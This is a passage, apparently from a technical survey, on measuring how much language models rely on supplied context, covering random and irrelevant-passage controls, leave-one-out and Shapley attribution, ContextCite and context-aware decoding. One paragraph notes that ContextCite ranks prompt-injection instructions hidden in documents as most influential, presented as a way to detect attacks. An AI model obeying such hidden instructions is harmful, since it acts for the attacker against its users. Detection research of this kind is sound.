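Mohammed and Niculae count a model as using the correct context if it does better with correct context than with random context. The concatenation model passes this test, but the multi-encoder model fails it despite having the best BLEU score. But the sentence-level model had the largest difference in CXMI, 0.88, even though its translations were nearly useless with either context.

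The split into presence and content explains this. For the concatenation model, presence is −0.320 and content is +0.334, for a total of +0.014. Nearly all of the content score comes from the random tokens hurting the model's predictions, which the real sentences didn't do. A comparison with random tokens therefore measures both how easily noise disrupts a model's predictions and how much the model uses its context.

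The ContraPro pronoun test gives better evidence that the concatenation model used context. That model's accuracy rose from 45% without context to 58% with five sentences of context, while the multi-encoder model's stayed at 43%. So Mohammed and Niculae were probably right about these two models, but they couldn't have established this from the comparison with random tokens alone.

Their later study of large language models, *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?*, added a better control that uses sentences and translations from a different document. The table gives COMET scores for English-to-German translation.

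| Model | No context | Random tokens | Other document | Correct context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 9B Instruct | 85.8 | 85.2 | 85.7 | 86.3 |
| TowerInstruct 13B | 85.1 | 84.8 | 85.2 | 85.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 79.0 | 42.6 | 79.8 | 81.2 |

Llama 2 seems to depend heavily on its context when that context is compared with random tokens (a difference of 38.6 points), but the difference is 1.4 points when the context is compared with another document.

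A model could ignore random tokens and still make good use of real sentences, so the stronger models' robustness to random tokens isn't enough to support the study's conclusion that they use context poorly. EuroLLM's BLEU score was 28.6 without context, 28.8 with context from another document and 30.8 with the correct context, so almost all of its gain came from the context's content. The pronoun results support the study's conclusion better, because EuroLLM produced the right German pronoun 29.7% of the time without context and 29.6% with it, when guessing would give 33.3%.

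Random text can also serve as a control for changes inside a model. In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, Ovcharov (2026) measured how far adding worked examples to a prompt moved a model's internal representation of a question. Random text of the same length produced between 11% and 79% of that movement, depending on the model. After Ovcharov subtracted the movement due to random text, the remainder predicted how much the examples helped (a rank correlation of 0.65 over ten models), while the total movement didn't (an ordinary correlation of 0.20).

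The contrast is weaker than it looks, because a rank correlation for the total movement, calculated from the same per-model figures, is about 0.4. Subtraction is also less exact here than with log-likelihoods, because the random text and the examples may move the representation in different directions. Ovcharov acknowledges that random text differs from real examples in more than content, including syntax and predictability.

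### When context only helps training

Earlier work helps explain the multi-encoder model's good BLEU score. In *Does Multi-Encoder Help?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained translation models with a context encoder and gave that encoder one of three inputs: the previous sentence, a string of random words, or the same sentence every time. These are the BLEU scores for one of their designs, translating English to German, at two rates of dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training to prevent overfitting).

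| Input to the context encoder | Dropout 0.1 | Dropout 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No context encoder | 28.9 | 30.2 |
| Previous sentence | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| Random words | 29.9 | 30.7 |
| Fixed sentence | 29.3 | 30.8 |

Random words helped about as much as real context. The model trained on real context still scored 31.0 after Li and colleagues switched off its context encoder. In a second design, adding random noise in place of context scored slightly higher than using real context (30.9 against 30.7). They conclude that the encoder mostly acted as a regulariser, disturbing training in a way that reduced overfitting. The benefit of random context and noise shrank as the training data grew from 500,000 to 5 million sentence pairs.

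*A Case Study on Context Encoding* (2023) also found that multi-encoder models could translate pronouns well with random context. But the encoder's output depended on which context it received, so according to the paper, the encoder probably does more than generate noise.

Another reason to use one model for both measurements is that, with two separately trained models, any benefit from regularisation would look like a benefit from the context.

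### Same-topic and irrelevant law

A benchmark on Bangladeshi law shows how much the choice of control can matter. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (Mahadi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) has 150 multiple-choice questions, each with five sections from a single act. One of these, the governing section, contains the rule needed to answer. In a second condition, the governing section is replaced with another section of the same act, so the prompt still has five sections.

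An answer counts as right only if the model chooses it in all four orders of the options. The table splits each model's gain, counted in questions, into the part due to same-act text and the part due to the governing section.

| Model | Right without law | Change from same-act text | Change from the governing section | Right with law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43 | −7 | +5 | 41 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 58 | +16 | +12 | 86 |
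| Llama 3.2 3B | 76 | +11 | +15 | 102 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 86 | +10 | +19 | 115 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 105 | −1 | +23 | 127 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 115 | +4 | +22 | 141 |

Compared with a prompt containing no law, Qwen3.5 0.8B gained 28 questions and Gemma 4 E2B gained 22. But more than half of Qwen's gain came from text without the governing section, while all of Gemma's came from the governing section. The comparison with no law would therefore wrongly rank Qwen above Gemma in reliance on the relevant rule. The no-law prompt also still contained a placeholder notice that no context had been provided.

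Mahadi and colleagues also used 199 real bar exam questions, in Bangla and in English translation, with law found by a search system. Their control was irrelevant legal text. The first version was only about a quarter as long as the retrieved law, so they rebuilt it to a median of 2,000 characters, against 2,002 for the law. Before fine-tuning, the irrelevant text lowered the English scores of all six models by 1.0 to 4.6 percentage points. In Bangla it raised the scores of four models and lowered the score of only one. Comparing the retrieved law with irrelevant text instead of no text therefore makes the law look more useful in English but mostly less useful in Bangla.

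The choice of control also affected which model seemed to have improved after fine-tuning. To test whether training on legal questions made the retrieved law more useful to a model, the researchers subtracted the gain from law before training from the gain after it. For Llama 3.2 3B in Bangla, the increase was 8.1 points measured against no law, but 2.9 measured against irrelevant law, which was not distinguishable from zero. For Qwen3.5 4B, it was 3.5 points against no law and 5.9 against irrelevant law, and only the second was distinguishable from zero. These estimates are rough because many of the Bangla scores were below 10%.

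### Small averages can hide large effects

An irrelevant passage may change many of a model's individual answers while hardly changing its average accuracy. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of invented words in front of questions from four benchmarks. They asked each question 20 times without the added text and twice with each of ten different texts.

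GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark, and GPT-5.4's by at most 2.1. Changes on individual questions were often much larger, but the gains and losses mostly cancelled out. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Mistral Large 3's accuracy fell by an average of 53.2 points on the tenth of questions with the largest drops.

These figures needed a correction because random sampling produces apparent changes even when the added text has no effect. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, its accuracy on two sets of 20 attempts will differ by about 12.5 percentage points on average. Selecting the worst tenth of questions increases this error, because those are the questions with the unluckiest samples.

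To estimate the size of this error, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly drew two groups of answers from the no-context attempts and treated one group as if it had come from prompts with added text. Any difference between such groups is noise, so they subtracted the average difference from the observed values. These are the figures, in percentage points, for MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions.

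| | Observed | Noise | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, average change ignoring sign | 6.7 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.4, average fall in the worst tenth | 36.8 | 10.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-5.5, average change ignoring sign | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.5, average fall in the worst tenth | 20.6 | 10.6 | 10.0 |

Noise makes up about half of GPT-5.5's apparent instability. A second check used half of the attempts to choose the worst tenth and the other half to measure the fall. The fall was 29.0 points for GPT-5.4 and 12.0 for GPT-5.5, close to the corrected figures.

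Conditional PMI avoids this sampling noise because it is computed directly from the answer's probability. But a single irrelevant passage can still change one question's score a great deal in either direction, so the average presence effect over a test set does not predict the size of the effect for a particular answer.

A control run on one model can't replace a control run on another. On MMLU-Pro, the changes in different models had an average correlation of 0.00, although each model's own changes were fairly consistent between two halves of its attempts (0.73 on average). A short control passage is also a poor predictor of a long document's effect. Even 10 tokens of invented words caused some instability, but for GPT-5.4 the changes from 10 tokens had a correlation of only 0.08 with those from 10,000 tokens.

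Reasoning before answering reduced the instability but didn't remove it. When GPT-4.1 reasoned step by step, the average fall in the worst tenth of MMLU-Pro questions shrank from 19.7 to 6.4 points.

### Which conditions to use

A good design scores the same text with the same model and the same wording under four conditions:

1. **Nothing.** This gives the usual conditional PMI, so that others can compare their results with it.
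2. **Several irrelevant passages.** They should come from the same collection as the real context and match its length, format and language. Passages retrieved for other questions are a convenient source, after a check that none contains the answer or a rival to it.
3. **A same-topic passage without the key fact.** This separates the effect of the topic from the effect of the evidence.
4. **The real context.**

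Comparing the real context with more irrelevant passages gives stronger evidence about a single answer. If the real context were no different from 19 irrelevant passages, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of giving the answer the highest log-likelihood of the 20. With one irrelevant passage, the chance would be 1 in 2. For an average over a large test set, one irrelevant passage per question may be enough, because the differences between passages tend to cancel out.

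Random tokens are worth adding only to test how a model handles noise. If there is room for just one comparison, an irrelevant passage is better for finding out whether the model relied on a document's content, while an empty context is better for deciding whether to supply documents at all, since the alternative in practice is to supply nothing.

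## Finding which passage the output depends on

The conditional PMI of a whole context shows how much that context raised an answer's probability, but not which part of it did so. To find out, researchers remove one passage at a time and score the same answer again, as Vankov and colleagues did with three abstracts. This works well when only one passage contains the relevant fact, and badly when several do.

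### Removing one passage at a time

The leave-one-out drop is the fall in the answer's log-likelihood when one passage is missing:

$$d_i = \log p(y \mid x, c) - \log p(y \mid x, c \setminus c_i)$$

This is the conditional PMI of the answer and passage $c_i$, with the other passages treated as part of the input. To compute it, we score the answer with every passage present, score it again with only $c_i$ removed, and subtract the second score from the first. We repeat this for each passage. The following results are for an invented example with three passages.

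| Passage removed | Log-likelihood of the answer | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.0 | |
| A | −3.1 | 0.1 |
| B | −7.0 | 4.0 |
| C | −2.8 | −0.2 |

The answer depends mostly on B, and C made it slightly less likely.

For *k* passages this takes *k* + 1 runs of the model. Each run only scores a finished text, which is much faster than generating one, and the runs can go in parallel. The number of runs becomes a problem when the context is split into small pieces. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) treats each sentence as a separate piece. In one of its question sets, the contexts are Wikipedia articles that average 166 sentences, with a maximum of 872, so this method can need hundreds of runs for a single answer.

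Deleting text can also have side effects. If the passages are numbered, deleting passage 2 turns passage 3 into passage 2, and an answer that cites "3" becomes less likely for that reason alone. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *The Laws of Context Allocation* by keeping every passage's label fixed. Deleting single sentences needs more care because it can change the meaning of the sentences that remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco," where deleting the second sentence makes "he" refer to John instead of Charlie.

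### When two passages state the same fact

Suppose that A and B both state the fact that the answer needs.

| Passages present | Log-likelihood of the answer |
|---|---|
| A and B | −2.0 |
| Only A | −2.1 |
| Only B | −2.1 |
| Neither | −6.0 |

Each passage has a leave-one-out drop of 0.1, because the other passage compensates when it is removed. Removing both gives a drop of 4.0. Someone who looked only at the individual drops would conclude that the answer hardly depended on the context.

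The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, deals with this by averaging over orders. Start with no passages and add them one at a time. If A comes first, it raises the log-likelihood from −6.0 to −2.1 and contributes 3.9, and B then contributes 0.1. If B comes first, the contributions are the other way round. Each passage's average is (3.9 + 0.1) / 2, or 2.0. For *k* passages, the formula is

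$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{k!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \big[ \log p(y \mid x, \text{passages before } i, c_i) - \log p(y \mid x, \text{passages before } i) \big]$$

The contributions in any one order add up to the conditional PMI of the whole context, so the Shapley values do too. Here they add up to 4.0. The leave-one-out drop is based only on the orders in which the passage comes last.

Exact Shapley values require a score for every combination of passages, which means 1,024 scores for 10 passages and over a million for 20. Leave-one-out needs only 11 and 21. In practice, researchers estimate Shapley values from a sample of the combinations.

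Shapley values also don't distinguish interchangeable passages from passages that are both needed. Suppose instead that the question needs both passages, because A names a society's president and B gives that person's birthplace. The log-likelihood is −2.0 with both and −6.0 with only one or neither. The Shapley values are again 2.0 each, but the leave-one-out drops are now 4.0 each. Comparing these single drops with the joint drop from removing both passages shows the difference and takes only one more run. The passages overlap if the single drops add up to much less than the joint drop, and depend on each other if they add up to more.

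### ContextCite: fitting a model to random removals

ContextCite estimates the effect of each sentence from a small number of random removals:

1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Keep or remove each sentence at random, with equal probability.
3. Compute the probability *p* of the original answer with the sentences that remain, and convert it to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).
4. Repeat this, typically 32 times.
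5. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present. Each sentence's weight is its score.

Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, which suits a linear model better than probabilities do. For a long answer, whose probability is tiny, they are almost the same as the log-likelihood. With $g_j$ for the log-odds in run *j*, and $v_{ji}$ equal to 1 if sentence *i* was present and 0 if not, the fit minimises

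$$\sum_{j} \Big( g_j - b - \sum_i w_i v_{ji} \Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

The second term penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero, a technique called LASSO. With this penalty, 32 runs are enough for a context with far more than 32 sentences, provided that only a few of them matter. To check that only a few do, Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted the sentences whose removal changed the probability of a statement in the response by at least a factor of two. For 95% of statements, the count was at most 11 when the task was summarising news and at most 6 when it was answering questions. In one example, Llama 3 8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from an article of 98 sentences. The two largest weights were 58.1 and 33.9, and the third was 3.06.

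The same runs can be used to attribute every sentence of the answer. The method uses the probability of each sentence given the earlier part of the answer, so it can miss an indirect dependence on the source. If the answer is "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence follows from the first, which stays in place when the source is removed. The second sentence may therefore appear to have no source.

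Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate the scores with two measures:

- **Top-*k* log-probability drop.** Remove the *k* highest-scoring sentences together and measure the fall in the answer's log-likelihood. A larger fall means the method found more influential sentences. For *k* = 1, no method can beat leave-one-out, which tests every single removal.
- **Linear datamodeling score (LDS).** Make some new random removals and predict the effect of each by adding up the scores of the sentences that remain. LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the answer's actual probabilities.

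ContextCite was tested with Llama 3 8B and Phi-3 mini on two question-answering datasets and one of news summaries. With 32 runs, it matched or beat leave-one-out, similarity between text embeddings, and scores from the model's gradients or attention weights. Attention scores came close for Llama but did badly for Phi-3. ContextCite also found more influential sentences than Kernel SHAP, which fits the same kind of linear model but weights the runs to estimate Shapley values. The advantage was largest when there were few runs.

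Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that the linear model fails when many sentences contain the same information. The example of two interchangeable passages illustrates this, since a linear model fitted to its four log-likelihoods without the penalty gives each passage a weight of 2.0.

| Passages present | Actual | Predicted by the linear model |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | −2.0 | −1.05 |
| Only one | −2.1 | −3.05 |
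| Neither | −6.0 | −5.05 |

Both passages receive weight, which improves on leave-one-out. But the fitted model predicts that removing one passage lowers the score by 2.0 nats, when the actual drop is 0.1. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest testing for such failures by computing LDS on a few removals kept out of the fit, but LDS would be a perfect 1 here because the predictions are in the right order. Comparing the predicted and actual values directly would reveal the problem.

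More repetition makes a fact's effect harder to detect. If ten sentences state the same fact, a random removal has a 1 in 1,024 chance of deleting all ten. There is a 97% chance that none of 32 runs does so, and the fact then appears to have no effect.

### Scoring single claims

*SCORE* applies leave-one-out to claims instead of passages. GPT-4o lists the separate claims in the retrieved documents, leaving out repetitions. This reduces the redundancy problem but doesn't remove claims that partly imply one another. An open model then scores the answer with all the claims in its context, and again with each claim removed in turn.

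Confidence, *f*, is the mean log-probability of the answer's *T* tokens, converted back into a probability as before. The absolute score of a claim is the fall in confidence when the claim is removed, and the relative score divides this by the confidence with all claims present:

$$\Delta_i = f(c) - f(c \setminus c_i), \qquad \delta_i = \frac{\Delta_i}{f(c)} = 1 - e^{-d_i / T}$$

The relative score is therefore the leave-one-out drop per token on a different scale. The absolute score also depends on the model's confidence given the full context. A drop of 0.1 nats per token always gives a relative score of 9.5%, but the absolute score is 0.086 if that confidence is 0.9 and 0.029 if it is 0.3. Dividing by this confidence doesn't change the ranking of claims for one answer, since they all share the same denominator, but it can change how claims from different answers compare.

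*SCORE* uses 1,412 questions about natural hazards and infrastructure, with answers by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5. Removing one claim lowered confidence by 1.3% to 1.7% on average, but a small average can result from one important claim or from many that matter slightly. With 40 claims, the mean is 1% if removing one of them lowers confidence by 40% and removing any other has no effect, or if removing each one lowers it by 1%. The individual scores are therefore more useful for finding a source.

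The results also depend on the scoring model. Scores from Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen models correlated with one another at 0.79 to 0.87, but their correlations with scores from Gemma 2 9B and Ministral 8B were between −0.10 and 0.06, or practically no agreement. The researchers excluded Gemma and Ministral because these models' confidence in an answer changed unpredictably when the list of claims replaced the full documents. That is a sensible reason, but it means anyone using a new scoring model needs to run the same check first.

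In a test with 50 questions, the scores correlated at 0.43 with people's ratings of how much the answer used the documents. Two people rating the same answer agreed less well (0.35). The raters saw only the texts, so they were probably judging how well the documents matched the answer rather than whether the model had relied on them.

### Off-topic and same-topic distractors

Measures of relevance take much less computation than removing passages, because they only compare each passage with the question. Whether they seem good enough depends on the other passages in the context. Liu and colleagues tested this with sets of passages in which exactly two were meant to provide the answers. The rest were one of two kinds of distractor: passages retrieved for unrelated questions, or passages retrieved for the same question that didn't contain an answer. The table shows how well three methods picked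 out the two answer passages. BM25 is a standard search formula based on shared words.

| AUC | Off-topic distractors, 24 passages | Same-topic distractors, 3 passages |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | near 1.0 | 0.444 |
| Embedding similarity to the question | near 1.0 | 0.484 |
| Leave-one-out drop | 0.829 | 0.876 |

With off-topic distractors, both relevance measures look almost perfect and leave-one-out looks clearly worse. When the distractors are on the same topic, the relevance measures do no better than chance, while leave-one-out hardly changes and still has an AUC of 0.824 with 24 same-topic passages. Word overlap can separate a passage about the question from one about something else, regardless of how the model used them. Search systems mostly return passages on the right topic, so the same-topic test is much closer to normal use.

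Liu and colleagues also tested redundancy by using distractors that repeated the answers. They measured the share of the answers that the two top-ranked passages contained between them. Leave-one-out reached 79%, 14 percentage points above a random ranking. ContextCite was 10.5 points above random, while BM25 did no better than random. So leave-one-out can still be useful when passages overlap, perhaps because real passages seldom overlap as completely as in the example above. But a random ranking already covered about 65% of the answers, which limited how much any method could improve on it.

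These figures show how well each method finds passages that contain an answer, which are not necessarily the passages the model used. If the model already knows an answer, a perfect measure of reliance would give the passage containing it a low score, and the evaluation would count that as an error.

Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, get closer to observed use. They gave models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters two passages that contradicted each other and the model's own knowledge. For example, one passage placed the headquarters of the Welsh football club Newport County in Ankara, and the other placed it in Calgary. The model's answer therefore shows which passage it followed.

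They compared four methods that score individual words. One of these, feature ablation, applies leave-one-out to words. It replaces each word fragment with a blank token and measures the change in the answer's score. Knowing its five highest scores in each passage reduced the uncertainty about which passage the model had followed by 17.9%. The best method, MechLight, reduced it by 24.9%. MechLight uses the weights of one attention head (a part of the network that draws information from earlier words), but selecting that head requires comparing the two competing answers, which a user would first have to identify.

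All four methods did worse in long contexts, and each was biased towards one position. Feature ablation tended to favour the later passage, and MechLight the earlier one. Swapping the passages didn't remove the bias. Sun and colleagues removed single tokens, so their results may not apply to whole passages. Still, these results are a good reason to repeat a measurement with the passages in a different order.

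There is also no natural cut-off above which a passage counts as used. Liu and colleagues found that longer contexts led to longer, more cautious answers, which made the drop per token smaller. With freely written answers, up to 37% of the passages that didn't contain an answer passed a cut-off that should have let through 5%. They also report that the share of passages a model uses falls as the context grows, and attribute this to diluted attention. In one set of results, the share fell from 57.5% of 2 passages to 16.4% of 24, but the number of passages used rose from about 1.2 to 3.9, so the falling share doesn't show that the model used less context.

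### When the model already knows the answer

A passage can also have a small drop because the model already knows what it says. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, studied this by fine-tuning three models on a collection of cybersecurity texts and comparing each with its original version. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions, answered without any context, from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3 8B.

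Each of the 1,987 questions came with six passages, three from the training texts and three from texts that the models hadn't been trained on. Trinh and colleagues ranked the passages with four methods, before and after fine-tuning. They compared each method's two rankings using rank-biased overlap, which measures agreement from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top of the ranking.

| Method | How it scores a passage | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
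|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Linear model fitted to random removals | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| AttriBoT | Fast approximation of leave-one-out | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | Effect of removing the passage or of supplying it alone | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| TokenShapley | Shapley values from the model's internal representations | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

On this measure, two unrelated rankings of six passages would overlap by about 0.33 on average. Several of these figures are barely higher, so in those cases fine-tuning changed the rankings almost completely.

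Trinh and colleagues count this as a failure, because they think a passage that supports the answer should keep its score even if the model has since learned its content. That is reasonable for a measure of support, but a measure of reliance should give a lower score when the model no longer needs the passage. The comparison also can't show how much of the change comes from the new knowledge, since fine-tuning may alter a model's probabilities in other ways and rankings of nearly equal scores are unstable.

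A second test measured how well the scores identified passages from the training texts. It used only questions that the model had learned to answer without context. The rule was roughly that a low score meant the model already knew the passage. The best result was 52% correct, when guessing would give 50%. This isn't surprising, because removing a passage seldom matters when the model can answer without any of them. A low score therefore can't distinguish a passage the model already knows from an irrelevant one.

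Trinh and colleagues also measured the benefit of the context by accuracy instead of log-likelihood. For the original Qwen3 32B, the three passages that TracLLM ranked highest provided the full benefit on their own. Removing those three lost only 44% of it, because the other passages could partly replace them.

The choice of measure also affected which method looked best. ContextCite had the highest LDS for all three models on each of three standard datasets, with values from 0.77 to 0.97. On the cybersecurity questions, a measure that combined the two accuracy tests favoured TracLLM in seven of nine comparisons. LDS measures how well a method predicts the effects of random removals, which ContextCite learns to do.

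### A candidate source, not a citation

A passage with a large drop is a candidate source that someone should read. The drop is evidence that the model relied on the passage, but not that the passage supports the output. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish these as contributive and corroborative attribution. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, that sentence should get a high score even though it doesn't support what the model wrote.

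Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document, is an extreme case. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two kinds of attack, and it gave the hidden instruction the highest score in the context more than 95% of the time. These scores are very useful for finding an attack, even though the instruction would be unsuitable as a citation.

Checking whether the passage supports the answer is a separate step. Cohen-Wang and colleagues showed Llama 3 8B only the highest-scoring sentences for its own answer and asked whether the answer followed from them. Compared with showing it the whole context, this raised the AUC for identifying correct answers by up to 5%, depending on the number of sentences shown. The improvement is modest, and a model checking its own answer can repeat the error that produced it, so a person should still read the passage before citing it.

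A small drop in the answer's likelihood when a passage is removed doesn't show that the passage is irrelevant. Other passages may make the same point, or the model may already know the answer. Removing the passage along with those others tests the first possibility, and scoring the answer with no context tests the second.

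## Checking whether a higher score means a better output

A model can rely more on its context and still produce worse output, and its output can improve without any use of the context. The multi-encoder translation model had the best BLEU score in Mohammed and Niculae's comparison, even though it did not use its context. Word dropout raised BLEU even for a model that received no context. More reliance improves an output only if the context supplies correct information that the model lacks and the model can use that information.

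### Translating customer-service chats

Pombal and colleagues tested this on real conversations between English-speaking support agents and customers who write in German, French, Brazilian Portuguese, Korean or Dutch. Each language has about 2,000 test messages, and conversations average 28 to 47 messages, depending on the language. The context is the whole earlier conversation, in both languages. In one example, a model translates the Portuguese *anexos* as "annexes" when given only the current message, but as "attachments" when it also has the conversation, which makes clear that the topic is email.

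The experiment compared two models, each with seven billion parameters. TowerInstruct is a general translation model. TowerChat had the same general training, plus training on about 80,000 chat messages with the earlier conversation in the prompt. The control was TowerInstruct trained on the same messages without the earlier conversation. The table shows average COMET scores, multiplied by 100, without and with context.

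| Model | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct | 91.69 → 91.09 | 92.17 → 91.36 |
| TowerInstruct, trained on chats without context | 93.54 → 92.73 | 92.80 → 91.21 |
| TowerChat | 93.01 → 93.63 | 92.72 → 93.01 |

Context helped only TowerChat, the model trained to use it. When translating from English, TowerChat gained 0.62 points from context, but this overstates the benefit, because its score with context was only 0.09 points higher than the control model's score without context. The effect is clearer on words that the MuDA tagger marks as context-dependent. TowerChat's F1 score on these words, which measures agreement with the reference, rose from 79.5 to 86.6 for Portuguese and from 49.7 to 68.3 for Dutch, but didn't improve for Korean.

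Pombal and colleagues then sorted the messages into bins by P-CXMI and compared the average COMET score with and without context in each bin. TowerChat translated better with context where P-CXMI was positive and worse where it was negative, and the difference grew with the magnitude of P-CXMI. We would expect some agreement, because P-CXMI and COMET use the same reference. A context that makes the reference more likely will usually also move the model's translation towards it.

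The likelihood difference compares the translation written with context to the one written without it. It doesn't use a reference, so it could help decide which translation to send. For TowerChat, it predicted fairly well which one was better. On average, the more likely translation was the better one, whether it was written with or without context.

For TowerInstruct, a higher likelihood difference did not mean that context improved the translation. The translations written without context were better in every bin, including those where context had made the model more confident. The same was true for the control model in every bin except the highest, where the difference in quality was small.

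A reference-free score can therefore predict quality only if the model's confidence means much the same thing with and without context. TowerChat had learned from conversations how to use earlier messages, so its extra confidence was often justified, whereas TowerInstruct could become more confident in a worse translation. Anyone using such a score to choose outputs first needs to check it against known translations for the same model, because a successful check on TowerChat would not show that the score works for TowerInstruct.

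Pombal and colleagues also found that context helped most where TowerChat translated poorly without it, and they suggest supplying context only in those cases. But part of this pattern is due to chance, because the worst-scoring translations would tend to score better on a second attempt even if the context were useless.

### Scoring the question instead of the answer

The order of retrieved documents affects how accurately a model answers. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Pointwise Mutual Information as a Performance Gauge for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, look for a good order without knowing the answer. They place the documents before the question and score the question itself:

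$$\mathrm{PMI}(x; c) = \log p(x \mid c) - \log p(x)$$

For a fixed question, the second term is the same for every order, so the order with the highest PMI is the one that makes the question most likely. This likelihood is quick to compute because the model doesn't write anything. In their tests, computing it added 0.8 seconds to the 10 seconds needed to write an answer.

The derivation linking this score to accuracy uses two assumptions: the question has probability $p(x \mid c)$ given a right answer, and $p(x)$ given a wrong one. But $p(x \mid c)$ is the average of those two probabilities, weighted by how likely each kind of answer is. Both assumptions can therefore hold only if $p(x \mid c)$ equals $p(x)$, which makes the PMI zero, or if a wrong answer is impossible. This leaves the experiments as the support for the score.

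For one set of questions, Liu and colleagues moved the only document containing the answer through different positions among 10, 20 or 30 documents. The order with the highest PMI gave better accuracy than the order with the lowest in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 5.1 percentage points. On questions that need long explanations, the highest-PMI order did better in 24 of 30 comparisons, by at most 1.5 points.

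They also used the score to choose an order for 20 documents, on 500 questions.

| Accuracy (%) | Random order | Order with highest PMI | Answer document first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 62.9 | 65.2 | 69.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.7 | 51.3 | 66.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 61.5 | 63.3 | 66.4 |

The gains are modest, and for the base Llama model they are less than a fifth of what the best position would give.

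Liu and colleagues also report that models do better on questions with higher average PMI, but this evidence is harder to interpret because the PMI values they print are all negative, although relevant documents should make a question more likely. The values look like per-token log-likelihoods without $\log p(x)$ subtracted. The missing subtraction doesn't affect comparisons between document orders for one question, but if the comparison between questions uses the same values, the pattern may arise partly because common questions are both more likely and easier.

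A high score suggests that the documents are about the question and that the useful one is in a good position. It can't show that the answer they give is true or up to date.

### Rating a chatbot's replies

Ren, Sidhu and colleagues (2023), in *C-PMI*, applied a conditional PMI to conversation. They built on FED, an earlier measure that rates a reply by how likely a language model finds follow-ups such as "That's really interesting!" and "That's really boring." With *c* for the conversation so far, *y* for the reply and *h* for the follow-up, their score is

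$$\text{C-PMI}(c, y \mid h) = \log \frac{p(c, y, h)\,p(h)}{p(c, h)\,p(y, h)}$$

This measures the association between the conversation and the reply, given the follow-up. FED's formula subtracts the scores for positive follow-ups from the scores for negative ones. A strong association given "That's really interesting!" therefore counts against the reply, because Ren and colleagues take it to mean that the follow-up doesn't arise from the exchange. They divide each of the four log-likelihoods by its number of tokens, so the result isn't exactly a PMI.

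"C-PMI: Conditional Pointwise Mutual Information for Turn-level Dialogue Evaluation" tested the score on 455 examples from conversations with two chatbots. People had rated each example for eight qualities. The average rank correlation with these ratings stayed weak, rising from 0.147 to 0.239, which the abstract reports as a 62.6% relative improvement.

| Quality | FED | FED with C-PMI |
|---|---|---|
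| Interesting | 0.325 | 0.482 |
| Engaging | 0.176 | 0.370 |
| Specific | 0.230 | 0.287 |
| Correct | 0.159 | 0.176 |
| Relevant | 0.134 | 0.128 |

The improvement was largest for lively replies, and there was none for relevance, the quality closest to context use. Ren and colleagues produced the FED column by running the measure themselves. FED's earlier published figures were higher than C-PMI's for both correctness (0.262) and relevance (0.199).

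### Raising the score while the model writes

If more reliance made outputs better, forcing a model to rely more on its context should improve them. Context-aware decoding, a method from 2023, does this at every token:

$$q(y_t) \propto p(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}) \left[ \frac{p(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t})}{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \right]^{\alpha}$$

The method adds α times a token's conditional PMI to its log-probability, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) uses an α of 0.9 and notes that the method takes twice the computation because the model runs both with and without the context.

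The following invented cases use an α of 1 and treat all other answers as one.

| What the context does | Right answer, without → with context | Wrong answer, without → with context | Right / wrong after amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the model | 0.10 → 0.30 | 0.80 → 0.60 | 0.62 / 0.31 |
| Misleads the model | 0.80 → 0.60 | 0.10 → 0.30 | 0.31 / 0.62 |
| Repeats a known fact and hints at a rival | 0.97 → 0.90 | 0.005 → 0.08 | 0.39 / 0.60 |

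Amplification changes the most likely answer in all three cases, but it helps only in the first. The last case shows that even an accurate passage can cause an error, because an answer that is already almost certain can barely become more probable, while an unlikely one can become 16 times as probable.

*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* gives a real example that fits this pattern. The question is who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, and the passage says it was Michael Gambon. The model answered correctly with and without the passage. Context-aware decoding changed the answer to Richard Harris, the first actor.

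*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such changes help. For each model, it sorts questions by whether the model can answer them correctly without a passage, then supplies either a correct passage or one with a false answer. Each column of the table covers 400 questions and shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one, first with ordinary decoding and then with context-aware decoding (α = 1).

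| Model | Correct passage, model wrong alone | Correct passage, model right alone | False passage, model right alone |
|---|---|---|---|
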